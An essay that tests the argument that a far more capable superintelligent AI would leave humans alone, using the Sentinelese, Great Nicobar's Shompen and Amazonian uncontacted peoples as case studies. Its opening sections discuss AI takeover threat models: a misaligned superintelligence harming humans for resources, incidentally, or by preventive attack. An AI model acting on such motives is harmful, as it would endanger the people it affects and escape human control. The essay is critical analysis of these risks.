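# Would a technologically far-ahead actor threaten less advanced peoples? Uncontacted tribes, and superintelligent AI

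## The argument and what it assumes

According to the capability-gap argument, an actor with a large enough technological lead need not worry about whether weaker groups endanger it, and therefore has no reason to harm them. The usual example is the small number of Indigenous peoples who live without regular contact with outsiders, and whom some modern states leave alone. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly every task. On this view, humans would be to such a system roughly what a small island people is to India, and the system could safely leave them in peace.

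A capability gap is a difference in what two actors can do to each other and to the world, not in their worth, intelligence or culture. People who get food, shelter and medicine entirely from a forest have skills that almost everyone in an industrial city lacks, but they have no way to reach the city, which can send a helicopter over their forest. "Less advanced" likewise means only having less technological power.

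Discussions of the argument tend to confuse whether the weak endanger the strong with whether the strong endanger the weak, probably because the word "threat" fits both. A wide gap makes it less likely that the weak could hurt the strong, but it also makes it easier for the strong to hurt the weak, and safer, since nobody will retaliate. So a good argument that a superintelligence would have nothing to fear from humans doesn't show that humans would be safe from it.

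### From "no threat" to "no harm"

The economist Joshua Gans, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, put the argument briefly in 2023, after attending a public debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. People usually suppose that a machine would kill humans because humans threaten it, Gans wrote, but if the machine really is superintelligent, would they? Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

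1. One actor is far ahead of another group in what it can do.
2. So the weaker group cannot endanger it.
3. So it has no need to assess the weaker group as a possible threat.
4. So it has no motive to harm the weaker group.

The step from "no threat" to "no harm" needs the most support. Fear is one motive for harming people, but people have also killed or driven out their neighbours for their land, and a group that can't fight back is easier to rob. The conclusion follows only if fear is the strong actor's only motive for harm, or if its other motives are too weak to matter.

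Gans does try to fill this hole, arguing that far more resources lie off the Earth than on it, so a patient superintelligence would have little reason to fight over Earth's. It might also not yet know which things on Earth it will need, which is a reason not to destroy them. Both points are about the machine's goals, and neither follows from the size of the technological gap. Gans also concedes that a machine keeping its options open might control humans by some other means, which would fall well short of leaving them alone.

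David Hume started from much the same premise in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to ever make humans feel their resentment. Hume thought that rules of justice, including property, exist because they are useful between rough equals. Because these creatures are harmless, the rules would serve no purpose in dealing with them and would not protect them. The creatures would hold their possessions only by permission, and only compassion would limit what humans did to them.

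Hume also had a real case in mind. He wrote that European superiority over the peoples he called Indians "made us throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Humanity was the only safeguard he had left to the powerless, and Zagorac (2015) concluded in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that it isn't enough. On Hume's account, people can feel for almost anyone, but they mostly act for family, friends and others close by. Kindness to strangers is admirable but mostly not obligatory. None of this proves that the strong will harm the weak, but anyone who says they won't has to explain what would stop them.

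### The assessment inside "no need to assess"

A smaller, earlier problem is that an actor can't know a group is beneath its notice without looking at it. The actor has to know how large the technological gap is and that it will last, and be confident that no third party will arm the weaker group. An empire may be right that a hill people with spears can't hurt it, but not realize that a rival empire is about to sell them rifles.

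These beliefs are hard to get right in the AI case. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that two things make war more likely between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. They can also rise quickly and in jumps, so terms that suit both sides today may not suit the stronger side next year. Measurement errors matter less when the gap is enormous, because the stronger side can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be safe, but it first has to find out that the gap is that large.

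The dangerous third party may not exist yet. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The second superintelligence would not be weak like the people who made it.

A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that the strong actor needs to check only occasionally, and that checking takes little effort. That seems fair for a state and a few hundred people on an island. It is less reassuring when the weaker side learns fast, because the strong actor may then worry about what the group will become and consider a preventive attack, which means attacking the group while it is weak because it may be dangerous later.

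### When removal would pay

A little algebra helps to keep the motives apart. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for any real case. Suppose a strong actor deliberately considers removing a weaker group, whether by killing, expelling or subduing it. The actor gains by doing so if

**pL + R > c + V**

where

- *p* is the chance that the weak group causes the actor a serious loss,
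- *L* is the size of that loss,
- *R* is the value of the resources the actor would gain,
- *c* is the cost of removing the group, and
- *V* is the value the actor places on the group's survival, including any penalty it would suffer for harming the group.

The product *pL* is the loss the actor should expect on average if it leaves the group alone. Judge Learned Hand used the same kind of product in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, an American case about a barge that broke loose. He proposed that an owner is liable for an accident when the burden of preventing it is less than the probability of the accident times the injury. The argument here has the same structure, except that the precaution is getting rid of people.

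Now put in some invented numbers.

| Situation | pL | R | c | V | For removal | Against | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gap | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 50 | No |
| Very wide gap | 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Very wide gap, some value on survival | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.105 | No |
| The same, but the actor wants the resources | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.105 | Yes |

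Between the first two rows, the threat shrinks a thousandfold, from 10 to 0.01, yet removal becomes worthwhile because *c* falls ten-thousandfold. If *c* were 0.05 in the second row, removal still wouldn't be worthwhile, so a wider gap does not by itself justify attack in these terms. But in the capability-gap argument, *p* tends to fall while *c* is implicitly held fixed, and there is no good reason to hold it fixed when the same gap drives both.

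Goldstein's paper supports the idea that *c* falls. He uses a standard political science model in which two parties divide a pot of resources. Fighting destroys some of the pot, so there is a peaceful split that leaves both sides better off than war. Wars happen when the parties disagree about who would win, or can't trust each other to keep a deal. The model depends on war being destructive, so Goldstein sets aside AI systems dramatically stronger than humans. He notes that the losses from conflict shrink as the disparity in power grows, and that strategic models aren't useful for understanding a human who steps on an ant-hill.

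Gans, by contrast, thinks that killing humans might not be easy, and that they would be more of a threat to a machine that went to war with them. In other words, *c* stays high. That could be true, but it sits awkwardly beside the premise that humans are no threat. If they can make a war expensive, they have some power to hurt, and the gap is smaller than advertised. (The point about the small prize survives, since it concerns *R*.)

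As the gap grows, both *pL* and *c* approach zero. The argument is right that this removes fear as a motive for harm, but it also removes a deterrent, because doing harm becomes so easy. The outcome then depends on whether *R* exceeds *V*, meaning whether the strong actor wants what the group has more than it wants the group to survive.

*V* can come from many sources, such as moral conviction, a law with penalties, or usefulness. Another forum post, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, gives the example of humans and bees, where a vastly stronger species lives with a weaker one because both benefit. The example is only partly reassuring, though, because beekeepers value their bees but do not leave them alone.

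The test also misses incidental harm, which is a side effect of pursuing something else. The actor neither wishes to hurt the victim nor fears it, and never makes the calculation, so the result it would have given doesn't matter. Two AI researchers have used ants to make opposite points about this. In an interview with BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Jürgen Schmidhuber remarked that being smarter than ants doesn't lead people to kill them, and that there are still many more ants than humans. Max Tegmark, quoted in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, had in mind ants that are harmed because a more powerful creature with other goals got in their way, though it didn't hate them.

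Both seem right about ants, since ants in general are doing fine even though a new road destroys the nest beneath it. A people with only one homeland, or a species with only one planet, is in the position of that nest. *V* matters here too, in a different way, because only an actor that cares at least a little about the nest will check for it before digging.

### The Sentinelese as a picture of alignment

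The tribe analogy compares humans facing a far more capable AI with uncontacted peoples facing modern states. Yuli_Ban (2023) states it clearly in *Pink Shoggoths*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about what would follow if people built an aligned superintelligence, one whose aims fit human values. Yuli_Ban uses the example of the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. They have driven off visitors for well over a century, and India now leaves them alone.

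Yuli_Ban argues that the Sentinelese offer India almost nothing, occupy an island that could serve other purposes, and have killed people who came too close. On a cold calculation, India would wipe them out or forcibly assimilate them. Yuli_Ban says they are spared because outsiders respect their right to live as they choose, and distinguishes this respect from benevolence. A truly benevolent power would override their autonomy to give them modern medicine. Yuli_Ban suggests that an aligned superintelligence might instead treat humanity as India treats the Sentinelese. Another participant, MSRayne, replied that this would be better than extinction but that benevolence should still be the goal, even if some would call it colonialism.

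Yuli_Ban lists reasons for removing the islanders and then says that respect outweighs them. This differs from the capability-gap argument because Yuli_Ban never claims that India holds back because the islanders are harmless. In the terms of the test, *R* is above zero and *V* is larger. Elsewhere in the thread, the user baturinsky suggested that *V* could instead come from the fact that biological humans would be an irreplaceable source of data about the original species, as the Sentinelese are about uncontacted tribes.

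If the story about India is accurate, it is evidence that a strong actor which values a weaker people may spare them, but it can't show what an actor without such values would do. The superintelligence in the thought experiment is aligned by stipulation, so it values humans from the start. Anyone who uses the example as reassurance about a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ seriously from what its developers intended, overlooks that assumption.

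### What "uncontacted" means

Yuli_Ban also noted that the Sentinelese know about the outside world and choose to keep away from it, which is typical of uncontacted peoples. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a survey by Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples or groups in ten countries, more than 95 percent of them in the Amazon. They avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. The United Nations similarly defines them as peoples, or parts of peoples, who have no regular contact with the majority population and tend to shun all outsiders.

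Groups that avoid outsiders still interact with them a fair amount. Some raid nearby villages or shout warnings from a distance, and most have metal tools, which they trade for, take from neighbours or find abandoned.

Anthropologists have complained about the word "uncontacted" for years. A specialist on the highlands of Papua New Guinea, who had met people old enough to remember the first Australian patrols, wrote *Are there uncontacted tribes* (2008) for the anthropology group blog Savage Minds. He thought "first contact" described those patrols fairly but was a poor description for the supposed lost tribes in the news. A later post, *First contact again again* (2011), quotes his view that such peoples suffer precisely because they *are* in contact with a world that treats them badly. The preferred term in international law is "voluntary isolation", and some Brazilian anthropologists speak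 of refugees in their own land.

If a tribe has stayed out of reach by hiding, moving or shooting at boats, then its own efforts explain some of what looks like restraint by more powerful societies.

"Primitive" and "stone age" do more damage because they suggest a people left behind at an early stage that everyone else has passed through. That is wrong, since every society changes and a hunter with a steel machete is living in the present. Yuli_Ban's phrase for Sentinelese life, "pseudo-Paleolithic", has the same fault. Survival International's *Stamp It Out* campaign asked journalists to drop the two terms, and the Association of Social Anthropologists backed it. But Blackman, in *Drive to ban 'primitive' names sparks debate*, reported that some members worried about how supporting a pressure group would reflect on the discipline's academic rigour.

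The campaigners worry mainly about the practical effects of calling uncontacted peoples primitive. Survival International says officials, especially in Asia and the Pacific, have done so to justify settling them by force. An official who believes these peoples are primitive may think removing them is a kindness. In that case, *V* does not protect their way of life, however much he values their survival.

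## North Sentinel and Great Nicobar: one state, two policies

India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel, while on Great Nicobar it is clearing forest for a port, an airport and a town. Both islands are part of the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, an Indian territory in the eastern Indian Ocean. The Shompen live in the forest of Great Nicobar and, like the Sentinelese, are hunter-gatherers who mostly avoid outsiders. Neither people could seriously harm the Indian state. If a wide capability gap and a negligible threat were enough to make a strong actor leave people alone, India would treat the two islands alike.

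### Contact with the Sentinelese since 1880

Maurice Vidal Portman, the British officer in charge of the Andamanese peoples, went to North Sentinel in January 1880, when he was about twenty, to look for its inhabitants. He was probably the first European to set foot there, according to TheCollector's *North Sentinel Island, Home to One of the Last Uncontacted Tribes*. His party found a village and seized a woman and four children, then let the woman and one child go. A few days later they met a man, a woman and a child. The man drew his bow, but one of Portman's crew jumped on him before he could shoot. Portman took these three and the three children he had kept to Port Blair, the colonial capital, "in the interest of science", a phrase from his own account quoted in IFLScience's *The tribe that killed an American missionary are deeply hostile to outsiders*. The captives soon fell ill. The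 man and the woman died, and Portman sent the four children home with presents.

Portman thought the experiment had failed. History News Network's *Sentinelese Tribe That Killed American Has a History of Guarding Its Isolation* quotes him as writing that the British had done no more than "increase their general terror" of outsiders. Nobody knows whether the children took an infection back with them. Portman wanted to study the islanders; he neither feared them nor wanted their land. His case counts against the suggestion, in the forum thread on the Sentinelese and AI, that a weaker people's value as a source of data might protect it.

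After independence, India tried giving the Sentinelese gifts. The anthropologist Triloknath Pandit landed in 1967, and over the next two decades official parties returned repeatedly with coconuts and other presents, and often found armed men waiting on the beach. The first friendly meeting came on 4 January 1991. Madhumala Chattopadhyay, an anthropologist on that trip, told National Geographic that she had to declare in writing that she knew the risks and would not claim compensation if she was harmed. Her parents had to sign as well. The Quint quotes an account of one coconut visit in which five Sentinelese swam out to collect the nuts and others brought out a canoe.

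The government stopped its visits in the 1990s, after the islanders had finally welcomed them. When it sent a helicopter to check on the islanders after the December 2004 tsunami, a man on the beach shot arrows at the aircraft. In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. The father of one fisherman later argued that people should leave the islanders alone.

In 2018, John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, landed illegally on North Sentinel, hoping to convert the Sentinelese to Christianity. They killed him with arrows. The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe's island* recounts that the fishermen who had taken him there told police they saw islanders dragging his body along the beach. The authorities gave up trying to recover the body because they feared another approach would endanger or provoke the islanders.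 India has not prosecuted any Sentinelese person for these deaths.

The YouTuber in that headline is Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old from Arizona, who reached the island in an inflatable boat on 29 March 2025 after two failed attempts. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* says he blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, landed for roughly five minutes, and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. He said he wanted "to propel them thousands of years into the future". Police arrested him two days after the landing. He faced up to five years in prison and spent about four weeks in custody before a court gave him bail. The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence* reports that in April 2026 he paid a fine of 15,000 rupees (about $161) and left for the United States, having also served a jail term. He had to surrender his recordings but kept copies, and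 he posted a video of the visit on 22 May 2026.

He broke the Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation of 1956, which bars everyone, Indian or foreign, from the island and the waters around it. Reports differ on how far out the ban extends. CTV News' *US tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island* gives five kilometres, while The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber Mykhailo Polyakov Faces Custody Extension in Sentinel Island Breach Case* gives five nautical miles, nearly twice as far.

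Nobody has counted the Sentinelese properly, because that would require landing on their island. An expedition in 1986 saw 98 people. Indian census takers, looking from a distance, recorded 39 in 2001 and 15 in 2011. Most estimates lie between 50 and 200, but the widest range is 15 to 500.

### Why India leaves the Sentinelese alone

India could easily occupy North Sentinel. Other states have used provocations like those India has faced there as pretexts for conquest, but India has not, and it has fined a YouTuber who landed on the island. Four explanations are common: the islanders are no danger, their land is worth little, India respects their wishes, and officials know what contact did to neighbouring peoples.

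In 1880, Portman carried off six Sentinelese. In the 1970s, officials kept bringing them coconuts, and the government later banned visits. The Sentinelese posed almost no threat to the state throughout, so the lack of danger can't explain why policy changed. It does help explain why restraint is easy. A government can decline to avenge two fishermen and a missionary if it is sure that the Sentinelese will never attack Port Blair.

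Low land value is a better explanation, at least for why India has not settled the island. North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometres, mostly forest with reefs offshore, and the territory has hundreds of other islands. But low land value alone would not explain why India bans its own fishermen from the surrounding waters and prosecutes people who land.

Yuli_Ban favoured the explanation that officials respect the islanders' wishes. It has some support, since officials do cite the islanders' way of life as well as their health, but it doesn't fit the timing well. Visits continued even though the Sentinelese had for decades shot arrows to keep people away. They ended after some islanders had begun to accept gifts peacefully, when an official guided only by the islanders' wishes might have concluded that they were becoming more open to contact.

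Scientific American's *The American Killed by Asian Islanders Hoped to Save Their Souls* describes how the British founded a penal colony at Port Blair in 1858, met bows and arrows with gunfire, and held some of the neighbouring people in so-called Andaman Homes to pacify them. The colony's first superintendent had set out to show that his intentions were "of the most friendly character" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). The peoples around the colony, known together as the Great Andamanese, probably numbered about 5,000 when it began. Censuses counted 625 of them in 1901, 90 in 1931, 19 in 1961 and 44 in 2011. Disease caused many of the deaths, and NPR's *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* mentions measles and syphilis among the causes.

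The Jarawa, a few hundred people in the forests of the main Andaman islands, kept outsiders away with arrows until the late 1990s. By then India had built a trunk road through their territory. National Geographic describes tour operators running "human safaris" along it and getting children to dance for handouts. It also describes proud warriors becoming listless and alcoholic. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to close the stretch through the Jarawa reserve, but the traffic continued.

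National Geographic attributes the end of the visits to North Sentinel to failures like these and to the example of Brazil and its neighbours, which had moved away from forcing contact on isolated peoples. Most of the Jarawa's troubles with tourists came after 1991, so they can only help explain why India has not resumed the visits. But the Great Andamanese had collapsed long before then, and official attempts to settle other Andaman peoples had also gone badly.

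This explanation fits the timing best because what officials knew about contact did change. But it isn't sufficient, because knowing that visitors can kill a people restrains only an actor that would mind killing them. A state that wanted North Sentinel empty could have used what it learned from the Great Andamanese as a reason to send more visitors. Most likely, India places some value on the Sentinelese surviving as they are, has learned that visits endanger this, and gives up very little by staying away. Great Nicobar is a harder test because India would have to give up a lot to leave it alone.

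### A port on Great Nicobar

The Shompen number about 237 by the government's count and around a hundred in NPR's report. The state forbids most contact with them, mainly because they lack immunity to common diseases. They share Great Nicobar with about 1,100 Nicobarese, who live on the coast and deal regularly with outsiders. Settlers from the mainland also live on the island; the government began bringing them over about 50 years ago.

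NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy commission, proposed the Great Nicobar project in the late 2010s, and the project received environmental clearance in 2022, according to Global Voices' *Can the Great Nicobar Islands survive India's development aspirations?* (2026). The plan covers 166 square kilometres in three phases running to 2047. The Press Information Bureau's *Great Nicobar Project* (2026), a government briefing, lists a port able to handle 14.2 million standard containers a year, an airport for 4,000 passengers an hour at peak, a power plant and a new town. About 131 square kilometres of the site is forest, and the government expects to fell up to 711,000 trees. Mongabay-India's *Green tribunal rules in favour of Great Nicobar Island project* (2026) puts the cost at 810 billion rupees (roughly $9 billion).

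Some 84 square kilometres of the site lie inside the island's tribal reserve, which is about a ninth of the reserve. The government points out that 11 of these have been in other use since 1972. It is removing legal protection from the other 73 and adding 77 elsewhere, so that on paper the reserve grows by nearly four square kilometres. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on what the Shompen use each piece of land for, and an area total can't settle that. (To replace the trees felled in the first phase, the government is planting a forest in Haryana, in northern India, where no Shompen will ever hunt.)

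A group of scholars that included experts on genocide warned that the plan would mean the end of the Shompen. They based this on an expected 650,000 settlers, who would increase the island's population by about 8,000 percent. The historian Mark Levene told DW (*Will India's megaproject sink Great Nicobar island?*) that people could not survive on their own terms in such conditions and would suffer physically and be "psychically destroyed". This forecast depends on a settler number that the island may never reach. But even a much smaller town would bring many more outsiders to the edge of the forest, and the government is also planning for about a million tourists a year.

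The government replies that it will displace nobody. Its briefing describes an independent committee to monitor the welfare of the Shompen and Nicobarese, and consultations with tribal welfare officials and anthropologists. The environment minister, Bhupendra Yadav, has said the project "poses no threat to the island's tribal groups". Vishvajit Pandya, an anthropologist who met Shompen people during an official study in 2019, told NPR that the project's own maps include areas where the Shompen are known to live. The official environmental assessment proposed barbed wire to keep them and the newcomers apart.

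A promise not to displace people is also narrower than a promise not to harm them. When outsiders came to live beside the Great Andamanese, that was enough to reduce their population from thousands to dozens. Modern medicine and stricter rules on access could make a large difference this time, but nobody can say with confidence how large.

It is also hard to see how a people that avoids outsiders could consent to a container port. The government says it consulted ministries, welfare agencies and experts about tribal welfare. The Nicobarese can at least object. Barnabas Manju, one of their chiefs, told NPR that officials asked him to sign a consent letter without giving him time to read it. He says they promised that the project would spare his community's ancestral land, but he later saw a map showing part of the port on that land.

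Officials have shown little patience with critics. In one submission, quoted in The Wire's *NGT greenlights infra projects on Great Nicobar*, the government asked that "unsubstantiated and unfounded apprehension" not hold up a project of national importance. A senior official responsible for protecting Indigenous rights called the critics part of "an international conspiracy", according to Scientific American's *Great Nicobar Island Is a Paradise in Danger*.

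The courts have so far let the work continue. On 16 February 2026 the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, refused to interfere with the clearance, citing adequate safeguards and the project's strategic importance. It relied on a committee whose members came partly from ministries that had backed or approved the plan. The government has kept the committee's report secret on security grounds. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that bulldozers were at work in the forest by May.

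Other petitions, which claim that officials violated forest rights when they obtained consent, are before the Calcutta High Court. The government asked the Supreme Court to rule that the petitioners had no right to bring them, but the court declined on 5 October. Mehta reports in *Supreme Court Leaves Great Nicobar Project Petitions To Calcutta High Court* that during that hearing Justice Joymalya Bagchi said the Great Andamanese had merged into the wider population and asked whether the same should happen to the Shompen. Later that month the government argued in the High Court that Nicobarese leaders were "not necessary or proper parties" to the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders 'not necessary or proper parties'* (2026). The High Court had set the final hearing for 25 and 26 November.

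### How much the value of the land explains

The obvious difference between the islands is that Great Nicobar offers India commercial and military advantages, while North Sentinel offers nothing comparable. Great Nicobar lies about 40 nautical miles from the main East–West shipping route, near the Strait of Malacca, and its waters are naturally more than 20 metres deep. Nearly three-quarters of the Indian cargo that changes ships en route does so in foreign ports, and the government estimates that moving this trade to Indian ports would save $200 million to $220 million a year. The site also offers a naval presence close to Southeast Asia.

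Some specialists think the project would bring smaller gains than the government believes. Abhijit Singh, a former Indian naval officer, told NPR that the strategic and commercial gains were "a bit notional". He pointed out that India already has military bases in the region, and that the port would be over 700 miles from the mainland factories and markets it is meant to serve. If Singh is right, the Shompen are at risk for a port that may never pay for itself. That doesn't weaken the explanation, since governments act on what they believe land is worth.

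Fear also plays a part, though Delhi fears China rather than the Shompen. India's ruling party has promoted the project as a "strategic gateway to crush China". Settlers have long seen their presence in a similar way, and one told a public hearing that if they had fled after the 2004 tsunami, the Chinese flag would now be flying over the island. Rivalry between two strong states has made a harmless third party's land worth taking, a route to harm that the capability-gap argument overlooks.

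The removal test in the previous section doesn't quite fit Great Nicobar, because India is not proposing to remove the Shompen. It is proposing to build next to them and accept some risk that this destroys them. On the same kind of reckoning, a state would go ahead if

**R > qV + s**

where *R* and *V* are again the gain and the value placed on the people's survival, *q* is the chance that the project destroys them, and *s* is the cost of safeguards. Suppose *R* is 10, *V* is 100 and *s* is 1. An official who puts *q* at 1 percent will build, since 10 is more than 2. One who puts it at 50 percent will not, since 10 is less than 51. Both value the Shompen equally.

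Much of the public dispute is about *q*. The genocide scholars think the project will almost certainly destroy the Shompen, while ministers say the risk is negligible. The ministers may be sincere, but their belief is convenient for anyone who wants a port, and it is hard to reconcile with what officials say about North Sentinel. After Polyakov spent five minutes on a beach there, a senior police officer warned that outsiders who met the Sentinelese could endanger the tribe's survival. The government could reply that a town outside a fenced reserve is different from a stranger on the beach, but it would then have to keep hundreds of thousands of people out of the reserve for decades.

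Besides land value, the two cases differ in who else lives on the island. The Sentinelese have theirs to themselves, so India can protect them by closing the surrounding waters and patrolling them. Great Nicobar already had a town, roads and thousands of other residents, some of whom hope the project will bring jobs and better connections. Closing the whole island would mean moving these residents out. And because the settlement already exists, officials can tell themselves that they are extending it rather than invading a homeland.

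The two peoples also resist differently. The Sentinelese meet boats on an open beach with bows drawn, and photographs of them have been published worldwide. Any attempt to settle North Sentinel would begin with Indian forces shooting at them, probably on camera. The Shompen live inland, and a bulldozer driver can clear a lot of forest without seeing any of them. Harm to them would mostly be incidental, through infection or the loss of hunting grounds, and easier to deny.

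A change of government or of general attitude is a weaker explanation, because India is pursuing both policies at the same time. It was prosecuting Polyakov for landing on North Sentinel while preparing to build on Great Nicobar.

We can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the usefulness of the land, because there are only two islands and they differ in so many ways. The Jarawa case gives some further support for thinking the share is large. Their forest had no port site, but it lay in the path of a useful road, and the state kept the road open despite the harm and a court order. No one has found a comparable use for North Sentinel, so India's restraint there has not been tested in the same way.

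## Uncontacted peoples of the Amazon: harm without fear

Nearly all the world's uncontacted peoples live inland in the Amazon, so governments can't protect them by closing the sea around them. Their forests hold mahogany, gold and oil, and people who want these can usually walk, drive or take a boat in. If India leaves North Sentinel alone partly because nobody needs it, we should expect that kind of restraint to fail in the Amazon.

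### What the 2025 survey counted

In its October 2025 survey, Survival International reached a total of 196 by combining national figures that were not all counted the same way. For Brazil, which has 124 entries, the researchers counted every separate group, even when several probably belong to one people. Elsewhere they counted peoples, so the Mashco Piro of Peru are a single entry although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Peru has 28 entries, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13. Venezuela, Ecuador and Paraguay have eight between them, and India, Indonesia and West Papua have another eight. These add up to 199, which the researchers reduced to 196 to account for peoples who live on both sides of a border.

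To be accepted as real, a group needed direct accounts from at least two sources or evidence verified by the government concerned. Sometimes the only evidence is footprints, traps and abandoned shelters. In 2000 the same organisation's estimate was "at least 70". The estimate has risen because monitoring has improved and loggers and miners have pushed more people into view.

According to the survey, profit-driven industries, mostly resource extraction, threaten 96 percent of the groups. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent, and many groups face several of these at once. None of these industries enters the forest out of fear of the people living there. Government infrastructure plans threaten 38 groups, about a fifth. These are percentages of groups, not deaths, and they mostly reflect conditions in Brazil, which has almost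 two-thirds of the entries. They may also be slightly low, because some peoples in Colombia and West Papua live in places too dangerous or remote to assess.

Survival International also claims that almost half the groups, more than 90, could be wiped out within ten years if the activities threatening them continue. Daniel Aristizabal is secretary of IWG-PIACI, an international working group on the protection of isolated peoples. He told Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse the claim, though he thought the world was at a tipping point. His caution seems right, because a ten-year forecast needs some idea of how many people a group has and how fast outsiders are approaching, and for many groups nobody knows the population. The claim is better read as a campaigning organisation's warning. The figures for logging and mining are more reliable, since concessions can be found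 on a map.

### The Mashco Piro and their reserve

The Mashco Piro, who number about 750 and live in the forests of south-eastern Peru, are probably the largest uncontacted people in the world. Their ancestors fled towards the headwaters in the late 19th century from the rubber boom, when outsiders enslaved and killed Indigenous people across the region. Enslavers want the people themselves, so they prefer victims who can't fight back.

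Peru created the Madre de Dios Territorial Reserve for the Mashco Piro and two other peoples in 2002. Since 1999, FENAMAD, the region's Indigenous federation, had been giving the government evidence of where they lived. But the reserve covered only 34 percent of the territory identified, according to EarthRights International's *Indigenous Leaders in Peru Call for an End of Extractive Activities* (2026). That figure comes from the organisations now suing Peru, although the government accepted in 2016 that the reserve was too small. A month after creating the reserve, the state granted logging licences in the forest it had left out. Maderacre, one of the companies that log there, also sells carbon credits for the same forest, and the airline easyJet has bought some.

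In 2016 the government commission responsible for isolated peoples approved a study that recommended enlarging the reserve, but the state never put the enlargement into effect. Since then, more than 200 kilometres of logging roads have appeared in the area, by the count in AIDESEP's *En riesgo la vida y territorio del pueblo Mashco Piro*. (AIDESEP is a national federation of Indigenous organisations in the Peruvian Amazon.)

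In mid-2024 dozens of Mashco Piro appeared on a riverbank a few miles from the logging concessions, and Indigenous neighbours filmed them. At least two loggers died in violent encounters with the Mashco Piro that year. ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any Mashco Piro died. A death among them might never become known outside the forest. Survival International says armed loggers regularly seek them out or attack them. After illegal loggers forced contact on the Murunahua, another Peruvian people, in 1996, more than half of the Murunahua died, mainly from respiratory infections. One survivor, Jorge Murunahua, lost an eye when loggers shot him during that first contact.

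After the 2024 clashes, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, suspended its certificate for Maderera Canales Tahuamanu, a company logging in the area, and withdrew it permanently in 2025. *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the company built an illegal bridge to take bulldozers further into Mashco Piro territory. Losing the certificate can make logging less profitable, because some buyers care about the label, but Survival International says the logging has continued.

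Keiko Fujimori became president of Peru in July 2026. *Balance ambiental de Perú 2026* (Delfino, 2026) reports that one of her first acts was to ask Congress for powers that included changing environmental rules on natural resources. In late October, the commission turned against the enlargement it had backed ten years earlier. *Peru blocks the protection of 'uncontacted' Indigenous peoples' territory* (Mathieson, 2026) describes this as a rejection of the 2016 study, while ABC News describes it as a decision to revisit the study, so the enlargement may still be possible.

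The new president isn't the whole explanation. In September 2025, under Dina Boluarte, the same commission had voted 8 to 5 against the study for another proposed reserve, Yavari Mirim, as AIDESEP's *Gobierno de Dina Boluarte da la espalda a derechos* (2025) records. On 7 October 2026 it voted 8 to 6 against the study for a third, Atacuari, according to Actualidad Ambiental's *Rechazan estudio que sustenta la creación de reserva para proteger indígenas* (2026). Either study would have passed if two members had changed sides, with no change in Peru's technological lead over the people in those forests or in its safety from them.

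Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights heard a case on behalf of the Mashco Piro, Yora and Amahuaca on 24 and 25 September 2026. The court could still find Peru responsible for violating their rights. In 2025 it ruled that Ecuador had failed to protect two isolated peoples in Yasuni National Park. The penalty from such a ruling counts towards *V* in the removal test, but the prospect of one didn't change the commission's mind a month after the hearing.

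### The last man of Tanaru

In August 2022 a Brazilian government agent found a man dead in his hammock, surrounded by bright feathers, in the Tanaru territory in the state of Rondônia. He had died of natural causes after more than two decades alone. Nobody knew his name, his language or what his people had called themselves. Outsiders called him the Man of the Hole because he dug deep holes inside his houses and in the forest, perhaps to trap animals or to hide.

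According to Survival International, colonists, loggers and ranchers probably massacred his people from the 1970s onwards, and he escaped deeper into the forest. He died without anyone learning his full history. More is known about the Akuntsu, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, because survivors described what happened. Ranchers wanted the Akuntsu's forest for cattle, and from the 1970s their gunmen attacked repeatedly to clear it of people. Seven Akuntsu were left when government investigators met them in 1995, and three are alive today.

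The ranchers had little to fear from either people in a fight, but they may have feared the law, because proof that Indigenous people live on land can keep ranchers off it. When Jair Bolsonaro was president of Brazil, from 2019 to 2022, officials who wanted ranchers to have the Ituna Itatá territory worked together to hide signs that uncontacted people lived there. Even a militarily harmless people can obstruct a property claim if a stronger party might take its side. Legal protection without guards to enforce it can then give someone a reason to get rid of the people before anyone records their presence.

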